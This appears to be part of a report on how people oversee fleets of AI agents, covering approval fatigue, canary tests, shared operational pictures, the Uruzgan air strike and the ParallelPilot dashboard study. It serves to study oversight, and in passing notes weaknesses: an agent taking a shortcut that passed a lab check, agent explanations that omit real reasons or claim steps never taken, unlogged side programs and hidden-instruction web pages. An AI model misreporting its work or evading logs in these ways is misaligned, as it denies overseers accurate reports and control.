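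An unanswered approval request also creates a pressure that most alarms do not, because the agent stops until someone answers, and the quickest way to restart it is to click "approve". Someone who does this without reading the request has authorised an action, whereas a plant operator who acknowledges an alarm without reading it has not.

The control-room remedies are still useful:

- **Removal.** If nobody would do anything differently on learning that agent 4 has finished its third step, that message belongs in the trace.
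- **Ranking.** Requests to delete data or send money should come before requests to run tests, however confident the agent sounds about either.
- **Suppression.** If a database failure blocks 20 agents, one message about the database is better than 20 about the agents. But software that hides deletion warnings because it believes an agent is working on a private copy must be right about that. Deletions, payments and changes to permissions could be key alarms that no rule can hide.
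- **Heartbeat.** A test agent could break a harmless rule every few minutes. If no warning reaches the dashboard, the overseer knows that the other agents' silence means nothing. Each agent's status should also show its age, since "working normally" means little if the last update came 40 minutes ago.

### When the overseer wears out

These remedies take the overseer's ability as given, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens it. The user of an agent usually has to both get the work done and check that it is safe. Agents repeatedly ask for approval, which leads to approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

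Users then take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In a study of more than 100 developers, most missed harmful changes made by a coding agent, and many accepted such changes despite warnings.

The argument then extends Bainbridge's point about lost practice to people who delegate work to agents, including beginners who may never learn a task well enough to judge the result. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If developers use approvals to train or evaluate agents, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. People are then less likely to check carefully, so their next approvals are an even worse guide to the quality of the work.

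This is a position paper, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. Approval fatigue and the shortcuts seem the best supported, although the paper does not measure how often people approve requests or how that changes over a day. Much of the evidence on lost skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. An overseer who carefully reads six agents' code every day might even learn from it. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

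They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan still under way. This difference shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Air traffic controllers learned to follow a dozen moving aircraft, though they had years of training, limits on traffic and someone to relieve them.

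Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of the same support for overseers, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also want the person who approves the work to be different from the person who benefits from it. Overseers could record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, much as they might note what they expect a plan to contain. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the overseer has one review instead of many small interruptions.

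Organisations can also test overseers by planting known errors, called canaries, in agents' work. Like a heartbeat signal for an alarm system, this checks that the reviewer is still catching problems. It takes many trials, because someone who catches ten out of ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The organisation must also remove every canary before the work goes live.

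Review time is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that measures stop working once they become targets. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software times each review can leave the page open without reading it.

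Without some measure of this kind, a worn-out reviewer is hard to detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure gets through. Approvals keep arriving, each with a name and a time, so the record looks normal but, like the charts in Ohio, contains no new information.

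### What scientists checked in a biology lab

Reducing the number of messages does not settle what the remaining ones should show. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology lab where scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary lab tasks. Passi also co-wrote the paper on approval fatigue, so the two papers are not independent.

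In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to walk at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An approval request that showed only the final figures would not have revealed it, however carefully they read the request.

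Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, began with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something was wrong. Milford Haven's operators lacked this kind of overview, which checks a relationship that must hold if the work is right. Comparing the flows into and out of the vessel would have provided such a check.

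The plot could miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, which means showing the few cues that let someone recognise a failure while there is still time to act. They argue that to oversee a system well, people need to know what it can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control how it works and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Adding an approval button is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Someone who has to approve an agent's work without such an account may take the blame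 for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

This evidence comes from one lab, where scientists were looking for agents' mistakes and mostly examined the work afterwards. It shows how a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, but not how often that happens. The right cue also depends on the subject. Ryo knew how flies walk, and an overseer without that knowledge would not have known which plot to ask for.

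### Whether fewer prompts mean less oversight

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a policy that sends reviewers more approval requests can be less safe than one that sends fewer, because reviewers get tired. But removing a request, such as one an agent makes before changing a file, also removes a chance to stop a harmful action. An organisation therefore has to decide where to direct reviewers' limited attention.

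This answer works when it raises the share of harmful actions that a person stops. That share is r × c, where r is the share of harmful actions that a policy sends to the person and c is the share of those that the person catches. Suppose agents propose 300 actions a day. If the overseer has to approve all of them, r is 100%, but a tired overseer might catch only 20% of the harmful ones. If a filter sends only the 15 most worrying actions, including 80% of the harmful ones, and a less tired overseer catches 70% of those, the share stopped rises from 20% to 56%.

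These figures are invented, and the result depends on the filter. If it picked out only a quarter of the harmful actions, the overseer would stop 17.5% of them, fewer than before. With these catch rates, the filter has to pick out at least 29% of the harmful actions for the overseer to stop as many as before. So the objection is right about a bad filter, such as one that reduces interruptions by hiding whatever agents do most often. A filter that is an AI model can also raise false alarms, which use up the attention it was meant to save.

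A team can remove an approval prompt and still control the action. It can limit agents to a private copy where mistakes are easy to undo, block some actions outright, or have software do the checks that need no judgement. These controls can work even when an overseer is too tired to review requests carefully.

The filter's mistakes are harder to deal with, because they produce no signal. An overseer who sees 15 requests a day cannot tell what was among the other 285 actions. The team could add five of those, chosen at random, to each day's reviews, for a total of 20. Over a month, reviewers would check about 150 actions that the filter had passed. If they found nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful actions among those the filter passes would probably be below 2%. That could still mean about five a day, so although a random sample can reveal a poor filter, it cannot show that a good one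 is safe enough for actions nobody can undo.

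## Command centres: what a shared operational picture should contain

Alarms and approval requests alert an overseer to single events, but they do not show how the events are related. Military command centres do this with a shared operational picture, which soldiers call the common operational picture. It is usually a map of friendly and enemy forces, with video and written reports alongside, and it lets people in different places plan together without first asking each other where everything is.

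American military doctrine has defined the shared operational picture in two ways. In joint operations, it is a single identical display shared by more than one command. In the Army's definition, it is a display tailored to each user but built from common data. A pilot and a supply officer would look at the same screen under the joint definition. Under the Army's, their screens would differ but would always match on whether a bridge was open. Neither definition specifies which information belongs in the picture, and an air strike in Afghanistan in 2010 shows how important that choice is.

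### The Uruzgan air strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police. They were looking for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather, and a gunship crew spotted vehicles a few miles north, heading toward the village. A Predator drone then followed the vehicles, which soon numbered three. The ground commander authorised a strike, and at 08:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles.

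The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, including students, shopkeepers and families with children. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) lists some of the people who tracked the vehicles for more than four hours: the drone's crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the gunship's crew and the team on the ground. Officers at two command posts, in Kandahar and Bagram, could also watch the drone's video. Yet the investigation found that, even with so much data about a few vehicles, the ground commander lacked a clear understanding of who was in them, where they were, which way they were going and what they were likely to do. Position and direction are level 1 facts, the passengers' identity is mostly level 2, and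 their next move is level 3.

The most detailed account is Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory that draws on the investigation's 2,000-page file. The commander depended largely on radio reports, and several facts changed or disappeared before they could reach the people who needed them:

| What someone knew or asked for | What happened to it |
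|---|---|
| 05:38: the analysts in Florida report two children beside one vehicle | The drone's pilot passes on "two possible children". After 07:30 the crew call them early teens, the analysts agree, and the report shrinks to one adolescent |
| By 05:45: the commander asks for aircraft as a precaution | The helicopter crews hear that troops are already in contact with the enemy |
| 07:10: the analysts think the vehicles are leaving, and are too far away to be attacking the team from the side | The crew reply that it is too soon to tell, and do not pass the analysts' view to the ground |
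| After 07:35: an officer at Kandahar sees on a map that the vehicles are moving away | The command posts do not give the commander an analysis showing this |

The simplest thing missing from the picture was the distance between the passengers and the nearest troops. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, they were six or seven kilometres from the troops. About an hour later they were 11 kilometres away, and at the time of the strike they were 21 kilometres from the village. They rarely exceeded ten miles an hour on those roads, so even a direct drive back would have taken more than an hour. A display of the distance and how it was changing would have made it hard to believe that they were going to attack from the side. The commander instead got verbal descriptions. At 07:19 the pilot radioed that the road was "currently trending to the south", back toward the troops.

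At Kandahar, one large screen showed the drone's video and others showed maps of the route, but the mission log has no entries for two hours after 05:36. The officer running the night shift had been in the post for three weeks, and the three senior officers were asleep. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called this officer's monitoring "a pretty passive kind of watching". According to Geographical Imaginations' *Angry Eyes 2* (2015), staff at Bagram were just as passive and had 15 to 25 missions a day to monitor.

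The day officer at Kandahar arrived at 07:35 and needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. The officer saw the vehicles moving away and did not expect them to attack soon. The commander's last known plan was to let them come close before striking, so an air strike did not seem imminent either, and the officer went to fetch the unit's lawyer. According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), the decision to strike appears to have surprised the drone's crew too. The command post knew where the vehicles were going but did not know that the commander, who lacked that information, was about to strike.

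People still disagree about who was most to blame. McHale concluded that the drone's crew wanted to fire and that this skewed their reports. One investigator counted 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a target. The crew's squadron commander replied that the controller on the ground had been leaning toward a strike before the crew got involved. Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, finds merit in both views and points out that critics who rely on the transcript naturally focus on the crew, because it records the crew's conversations.

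That also limits what the case can show about awareness. The transcript, like the phone recordings from Ohio, is good evidence of what people believed at the time, but it mainly covers the crew. For the command posts, the investigators relied much more on later interviews, when everyone knew who had died. Nobody tested what these people knew at the time, as a freeze probe would have done.

### Working from goals to contents

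Goal-directed task analysis is one way to find out what information would help a commander. Mica Endsley developed the method for military aviation in the early 1990s, and others later applied it to command and control. The analyst interviews experienced people about their goals and arranges the answers into goals and subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst lists the decisions it involves, phrased as questions, and asks what someone would ideally need to know to answer each one, starting with projections and working down to basic facts. Other experienced people check the result.

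The analyst ignores existing screens and the usual order of work. People asked what they need will otherwise tend to describe the display they already have. For Ben, who oversees the agent adding refunds, one branch of the analysis might be:

- **Goal:** add refunds without breaking the rest of the program.
- **Decision:** should agent 5 continue now or wait?
- **Level 3:** will the program work once someone combines agent 5's changes with agent 2's?
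- **Level 2:** does agent 5's plan use a function that agent 2 is renaming?
- **Level 1:** which files and functions is each agent changing, and how far has each got?

Every item on the list has a reason to be on the screen. Ben needs to know about the payments file because it is relevant to a decision he has to make, but he does not need the name of every file that agent 5 has read. The analyst can then make the same kind of list for Ana, who oversees agent 2. The items that both Ben and Ana need are their requirements for shared awareness and belong in the shared picture.

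The method is only as good as the goals it starts from. Holder argues that the Americans at Uruzgan were focused on meeting the conditions for a lawful strike. They looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movements that could count as hostile. The crew reported seeing three rifles, but the passengers had no weapons. When the crew considered that the vehicles might be leaving, they imagined fighters who had called off an attack. An analysis that started from the question "Do we have grounds to fire?" would have put exactly what they were looking for on the screen. Starting from "Who are these people?" would have led to different items, such as signs of a family journey or of people travelling together for safety.

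Holder wrote the report for Article 36, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on weapons, and accepts that a single case cannot show how common such reasoning is. But the problem exists whatever one's view of the law. If Ben's main question is "what could this break?" rather than "can I approve this?", the analysis will include agent 2's renaming as well as a page of test results.

Goal-directed task analysis also needs people who know the job well. Designers could find experienced pilots and commanders to interview, but few people have long experience of overseeing fleets of AI agents. The work is also changing quickly, so an analysis from a year ago might miss decisions that overseers now make every day. Repeating the interviews after incidents would make sense, because people have just discovered something they needed to know.

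### Copying a screen or sharing part of it

Designers can avoid much of this analysis by giving everyone a copy of everyone else's display. Cheryl Bolstad and Endsley tested this in two experiments with a simulated air defence game. One player, the air commander, watched a radar screen and decided which approaching aircraft to destroy. The other, the intelligence officer, used three unreliable sensors to identify each aircraft. The players earned points for destroying enemy aircraft and received penalties for letting them reach the base.

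Bolstad and Endsley (1998) tested 16 pairs with and without a view of each other's monitors in the first experiment of *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*. The intelligence officers were slower to identify aircraft when they could see their partner's screen. But pairs who began with this view did well after they lost it, and their officers then made the fastest identifications. Bolstad and Endsley think they had learned their partner's job from the display and no longer had to spend time looking at it.

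Half of the pairs had also read each other's instructions and planned together before starting. These pairs averaged about 150 penalty points in each ten-minute block, compared with 218 for the other pairs. This suggests that two people sharing a fleet can take an easy first step by explaining their work to each other before anyone builds a display.

In the second experiment of *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, Bolstad and Endsley (1999) tested 18 new pairs. Six pairs had no shared display, six had partners who could see each other's whole screens, and six had a small panel showing only the information each person needed from their partner. The intelligence officer's panel listed the aircraft in order of distance from the base and gave the current reliability of each sensor. The air commander's panel showed the sensor readings behind each identification.

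Pairs with full copies earned the fewest points and received the most penalties. Pairs with the selective panel earned about as many points as those with no sharing and received slightly fewer penalties, though the difference in penalties was not statistically significant overall. The type of display made no difference to the scores when there were at most three aircraft on the screen. With six or nine, pairs with the selective panel received the fewest penalties. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence against copying everything than for sharing selected information instead of nothing.

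The pairs with full copies had the worst scores, even though they appeared to coordinate best. More than half of the aircraft their intelligence officers identified were ones their partner had requested, compared with fewer than 20% under the other conditions. Someone reading a team's performance report could easily mistake that high share for a sign of good performance.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The selective panel was on the player's own screen, while the full copy was on the next monitor, so part of the full copy's disadvantage may have come from turning to look at it. The statistical analysis treated 162 trials as independent, although they came from only 18 pairs, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Bolstad and Endsley also inferred team awareness from scores, timing and conversation, without ever asking the players what they knew.

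In *Banks and McKeran's* simulated process plant, the benefit appeared when something went wrong.

Banks and McKeran found that shared displays helped pairs of operators keep up their performance when faults arose, because they didn't need to ask each other as much about what was happening.

In the 1998 experiment, when the most reliable sensor gave no reading, intelligence officers acted as if it agreed with the other two. This did no measurable harm in the game, but a missing reading can hide a disagreement as easily as an agreement. When that sensor did disagree with the others, the officers identified fewer than 60% of the aircraft correctly. An overseer's screen should therefore distinguish "no conflict found" from "nobody has checked".

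### The same data, different meanings

Some researchers think that choosing the right contents is only part of the problem. In "The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking" (2013), Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma criticise what they call the information warehouse view, which is the assumption that facts collected in one place will mean the same thing to everyone who reads them. They observed disaster exercises in the Netherlands and found that emergency workers from different professions attached different meanings to the same information. A chemical cloud on a map may be a reason to keep a fire crew back, move residents or set up a hospital tent elsewhere.

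Wolbers and Boersma prefer the idea of a trading zone, where people with different expertise negotiate what information means for their joint work. People still have to discuss what the display shows.

Uruzgan supports the first half of this argument. The analysts and the drone's crew had the same video but disagreed about whether the vehicles were leaving. At Bagram, a colonel saw vehicles on empty roads and concluded that conditions were right for a strike, while his deputy thought the ground commander was right to wait. Calling a change of direction "flanking" implied a plan of attack. Army guidance later warned about this word, and the investigation led to an order for standard terminology in training.

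But people at Uruzgan did negotiate, and the result was worse than some of the original information. The analysts could reach the drone's crew only by text message, and the crew controlled what went out over the radio. When they disagreed about the children, the crew's doubts shaped the version the commander heard. Discussion seems to help only if the person with the inconvenient fact can reach the person making the decision, or if the shared picture preserves the original report. At Uruzgan, the picture could have shown "two children, analysts, 05:38" beside "crew unsure", so that the commander could ask why they differed.

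A shared picture can replace conversations about facts, but people still need time to discuss what the facts mean. In the experiments, sharing displays reduced some of the talking between players, and Banks and McKeran's operators benefited from asking fewer questions. Less talking is a clear gain when people need to know how reliable a sensor is, but it could be a loss when they have to decide whether a group of travellers is an army.

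The display can show Ana and Ben that agent 2 is renaming a function. But they may have to discuss whether to delay refunds for the rename, because Ana may care most about a clean program and Ben about a promised release date.

### What agents should reveal about their work

Everything so far concerns what people need to learn about a situation and from each other. An overseer also has to understand the agents. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's three levels into a model of agent transparency, which sets out what an agent should make visible to the person working with it:

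| Level | What the agent makes visible | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and planned actions | "I am adding refunds and will edit the payments file next" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working within | "I am reusing the existing payment function because refunds must follow the same rules" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "The tests should pass, but I am not sure how partial refunds work" |

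The second row would help Ben most with the conflict. It shows that agent 5's plan depends on the existing function, so he has a reason to check whether anyone is changing it.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent proposed two plans and marked one as its first choice. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent did not account for outside information, such as new intelligence or a change in the commander's intentions. Each participant completed separate blocks of missions with basic information about the plans, with the agent's reasoning added, and with both reasoning and projected uncertainty added.

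People made better decisions about the agent's advice when the agent gave them more information. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Their workload did not rise and they took no longer to respond, even though they had more to read.

This result is encouraging for overseers who have to judge a proposal while knowing something the agent does not. Ben is in a similar position if he knows about agent 2 and agent 5 doesn't. The result is less informative about six agents that act for an hour between proposals. The simulated agent's explanations were also part of the experiment's design, whereas an AI agent writes its own, which may omit the real reason for an action or describe a step it never took.

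Later reviews show mixed effects of transparency. Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, situation awareness, workload and performance. The overall trend was positive, especially where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, but results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. In an earlier review, Adella Bhaskara, Michael Skinner and Shayne Loft (2020) also found uneven evidence.

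The point about the main display fits Bolstad and Endsley's results. If agent 5 explains its reasoning in three good paragraphs on a page that Ben has to open, it may be transparent and he may still learn nothing. He could learn more from a single line beside the payments file that names the function the plan depends on.

### A picture for a fleet of AI agents

Command centres may soon face both problems together, because AI agents will help produce the picture as well as appear in it. Richard and colleagues describe Agent Network, a programme the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents are intended to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Such agents choose which sources to query, so a commander would need to know what they looked at as well as what they concluded.

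The National Academies committee says research on human awareness of AI systems should consider, among other things, a system's status, assignments, goals and progress, whether its data are valid, how confident it is, whether it can do the task and what it will do next. The table below turns these into entries for a fleet and adds items based on the earlier cases. It uses agent 5 as the example, and "log" means a record made by software that the agent cannot alter.

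| Entry | Example for agent 5 | Awareness level | Where it comes from | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and owner | Add refunds, for Ben | 1 | Log of the assignment | Evidence of what Ben asked for |
| Current step | Editing the payments file | 1 | Log of tool calls | Evidence |
| Permissions and resources held | Can change payment code, is using the test database | 1 | Log of access | Evidence |
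| Dependencies and conflicts | Plan uses a function that agent 2 is renaming | 2 | Agents' reported plans, which software compares with the log | Inference |
| Irreversible actions ahead | Will send one real refund as a final test | 3 | Agent's reported plan | Inference |
| Blocked requests | Has waited 12 minutes for access to customer records | 1 | Log of requests | Evidence |
| Forecast | Will finish in 20 minutes | 3 | Agent's report | Inference |
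| Uncertainty | Unsure how partial refunds work | 2 and 3 | Agent's report | Inference |
| Age and source of each item | Last tool call 5 seconds ago, plan 14 minutes old | 1 | Log of times and sources | Evidence |

All the entries backed by evidence are at level 1. Software can record that agent 5 opened a file, but someone or something still has to work out what that means and what will happen next. If the display showed only logs, it would be accurate, but Ben would have to find the conflict himself, and a display of inferences alone would resemble the reports that reached the commander at Uruzgan. The display therefore needs both, with each inference linked to the records behind it. Ben should be able to click on the conflict and see the two lines of code.

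Even the evidence in the logs is limited. The assignment log records Ben's request, but agent 5 may have understood it differently. A log of tool calls can prove that the agent ran a test, but not that the test was a good one. Logs also miss whatever happens outside the systems they cover. If agent 5 can start a program on another machine that keeps no log, an empty entry doesn't show that nothing happened.

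Agents' reports of their plans are still necessary, because logs cannot record an action that has not happened. For irreversible actions, Ben can check these reports against the access log. If agent 5 reports that it will only run tests but has permission to send real refunds, the display can show that its plan does not mention refunds. Ben could then remove the permission without having to decide whether the plan is honest.

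When an agent's report conflicts with the log, the display should show both. "Agent reports tests passed; log contains no test run" is more useful than a yellow warning light, because Ben can see at once what to ask. Showing both also helps if someone has tampered with what the agent reads. The National Academies committee warns that attackers may corrupt a system's input data in ways that are hard to detect. A web page with hidden instructions could change what agent 5 reports about its plan, but it could not remove the record that agent 5 opened the page.

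The shared picture should also show how often each agent's forecasts come true at a given level of confidence. Suppose agent 5 has made 50 forecasts with 90% confidence and 35 of them came true. It would help Ben to see that 70% success rate beside the agent's stated 90%. This correction is only useful while the agent and its tasks stay roughly the same. Collecting enough forecasts also takes time, so a new agent's forecast should not be shown with a percentage that looks more precise than it is.

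Each inference should show the age of its oldest input. Software might compare the plans of agents 2 and 5 every minute and label the result "one minute old". If agent 5's plan is 14 minutes old, the result is too, and the label makes old information look current.

Nine entries for each of six agents come to 54, and twenty agents would have 180. Bolstad and Endsley's results suggest that showing everyone all of them would be a mistake. Ben's screen could lead with conflicts, irreversible actions and blocked requests, which are most likely to need his decision, and keep the rest one click away. Ana's could include agent 5 only while its work affects hers. If she holds agent 2 back or approves its renaming, her decision should appear on Ben's screen too, since the information missing at Uruzgan included what the commander was about to do.

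The research supports some of these choices better than others. Goals, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty come from the transparency model, and experiments have tested them with simulated agents. Showing how old the data is would address the stale displays in the Ohio control room, and showing blocked requests would address the delays in drone supervision. Listing permissions and irreversible actions is based on a judgement about which mistakes are most serious, not on research into what people notice.

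Nobody has tested the whole set on people overseeing AI agents. A team could do so by replaying recorded work from six agents, with one planted conflict. Half the overseers would see this table and half the agents' ordinary summaries. A freeze probe just before the conflict caused damage would show which group had anticipated it. Some replays should contain no conflict, because otherwise a display that made people suspect every pair of agents would appear to work well.

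## ParallelPilot: a dashboard for developers running several coding agents

Many software developers run several coding agents at once and keep track of them with whatever screens and notes they have. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed some of them, built a display based on their habits, and tested it on 16 people, most of them less experienced. With the display, people finished more work and ran more agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control.

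### What developers had improvised

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several agents. Each participant shared a screen and walked through a real project. Participants estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents in parallel, 49% with one agent and 6% without AI. Eight typically ran three agents at once. The most anyone had run on their own screens was eight, though one participant also handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

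The participants mostly started extra agents to fill the several minutes an agent takes to finish a task, but then they had no free time left. One who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which fits the fan-out estimates for agents that often need help.

Ten of the 14 participants arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance. Five split the main screen between two to four agents, which made the windows so small that the participants easily missed details. Two stacked their terminals (text windows for giving commands) and watched each tab's spinner, a small animation that turns while a program is working. Three kept one agent in full view beside a code editor and the others in a side panel. The other four participants gave each agent a whole screen and switched between them. With every arrangement, participants who looked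 away often missed updates.

A spinner is a poor signal because, while it turns, it shows only that the program is running, as the diagnostics in Ohio did after the restart. When it stops, the agent may have finished, failed or asked a question, and the developer has to open the window to find out which.

Developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but developers missed them most consistently. They would return to a window and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. One called this "wasting my agent's time". Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had the same problem. The interviews cannot show how long the coding agents waited, and developers could only describe the delays they had eventually discovered.

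### Five practices

Long and colleagues group the developers' habits into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Before starting any agent, developers broke a large goal into tasks, decided which could run at the same time, and often chose one to watch closely while the others ran in the background. They also gave each agent the relevant files, the constraints and a description of what would count as success. Nine of the developers had reusable instructions for this.

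Isolating means keeping agents from interfering with each other's work. Eleven participants divided the work so that agents would not touch the same code. Two were more cautious and ran agents in parallel only on entirely separate projects, while one accepted overlaps and fixed the conflicts afterwards. Another participant had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

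Some developers gave each agent its own copy of the program, but this only postpones a conflict, as it did for agents 2 and 5. To avoid a conflict, the tasks must not overlap, or one must wait until the other is finished.

Logging makes up for the developer's limited memory. One participant could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it. Seven kept text files of decisions, attempts and results, which they read to catch up and later gave to the next agent as background. One read these files instead of the code.

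Observing means keeping the state of every agent in view, which is mostly level 1 awareness. Triaging means deciding which agent needs attention next, which requires some level 2 understanding of what an agent's silence or error means. Planning lets a developer do part of the level 3 work in advance, because someone who has foreseen a collision does not have to spot it while six agents are running.

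### How the tool works

ParallelPilot is a web application that runs beside the developer's usual terminals and code editor. Developers still answer and correct each agent in its own terminal.

Developers begin by pasting in their tickets, which are short descriptions of the work to be done, along with the code and any specifications. A language model then looks for two kinds of dependency. In an output dependency, one task needs the result of another and must run after it. In a shared-file conflict, the tasks can run in either order but should not run at the same time.

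In the paper's example, one ticket is for dividing a list into pages and another is for exporting it. Both would change the same file, so the plan assigns them to one agent, to do in sequence. A third ticket, for testing a new feature that retries failed imports, has to wait until the feature exists. The developer can rearrange the plan or ask an assistant about it. When the developer asks whether a fourth agent would save time, the assistant replies that it would not reduce the number of rounds, because some tasks would still have to wait for others.

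Once the agents are running, the tool keeps their logs at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | When a developer would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Every event and message, with times | To investigate exactly what happened |
| Session memory | A summary of an agent's decisions, changes and progress | To catch up after working on something else |
| Tracking summary | One line on what the agent is doing | To check progress at a glance |

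A small language model writes both kinds of summary from the record, so nobody has to interrupt an agent to ask for a recap.

The status board has a row for each agent and columns for tasks that are done, running and next. Each running task has a card showing a one-line summary and the files the agent has touched. The board refreshes about every 2.5 seconds. Another model reads the logs, and if it finds a question, an error or long inactivity, the card turns yellow and blinks, with a one-line explanation. If the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result. The task moves to the "done" column only when the developer confirms it.

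ParallelPilot sensibly keeps the agent's report that it has finished separate from the developer's acceptance, because the report may be wrong. The rest of the card mixes evidence with inference. The list of files comes from recorded events, but a model writes the sentence beside it, and refreshing that sentence every 2.5 seconds does not make it more accurate.

The inactivity warning also works as a partial heartbeat check on the logger. If the logger stopped recording an agent, that agent would appear idle and its card should eventually blink. Long and colleagues describe no similar check on the model that detects problems. If that model failed, the board could look normal while agents were in trouble. They also don't report how often the model's warnings were right.

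The board doesn't warn the developer when two agents stray into each other's work. The planner compares tasks before they start, much like Conflict Probe, but ParallelPilot has no equivalent of Conflict Alert. If agent 5 unexpectedly began editing the payments file, the file's name would appear on agent 5's card, and the developer would have to notice that it was also on agent 2's.

### The experiment

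Long and colleagues tested the tool with 16 developers from one company in August 2026. All had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at it. Each person worked on two small programs, a dating app and a shopping app, and used ParallelPilot for one of them. Four groups differed in which program they worked on first and which one they used the tool for, so that neither practice nor an easier program would favour one condition.

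Each program had six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two were linked, with one depending on the other, and two were independent. One ticket also left a product decision open, such as how the dating app should match people. Participants had 20 minutes for each program and could use three screens. Without ParallelPilot, they could still plan with a coding assistant, run several agents, make separate copies of the code and take notes.

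The table gives averages, except for the number of people who finished. The last six rows are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who finished all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes spent on the task | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
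| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput, the number of tickets finished per minute, rose by 63%. The increase in total tickets finished may understate the benefit, because 14 people with the tool ran out of tickets.

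The increase in agents is less impressive than it looks because ParallelPilot's plans use three agents by default, so people who accepted the plan would have run about three. The tool may have brought beginners up to the number that experienced developers usually run, without raising anyone's limit.

It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. Participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most tended to gain most in throughput (a rank correlation of 0.62). Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but improvement in these ratings was not significantly linked to throughput gains. This suggests that the plan contributed more to output than the board did, but it is only weak evidence because the study had 16 participants and made several comparisons.

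Some of the benefit may be possible without the software. Before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video that introduced the tool and the five practices. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six reported applying what they had learned when they later worked without it, particularly by asking which tasks shared files or depended on each other. This would have reduced the measured difference between working with and without the tool. A team without the tool could ask those two questions before starting any agents.

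The awareness results are weaker evidence than the ticket counts because participants rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to rise with success at the task. A freeze probe halfway through would have been easy to add.

Even the self-ratings improved unevenly. Participants' sense of overall progress rose by 2.63 points, but their sense of what each agent was working on rose by only 1.06, an increase that was not quite significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One participant described focusing less on individual agents and more on the whole.

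### Why control did not improve

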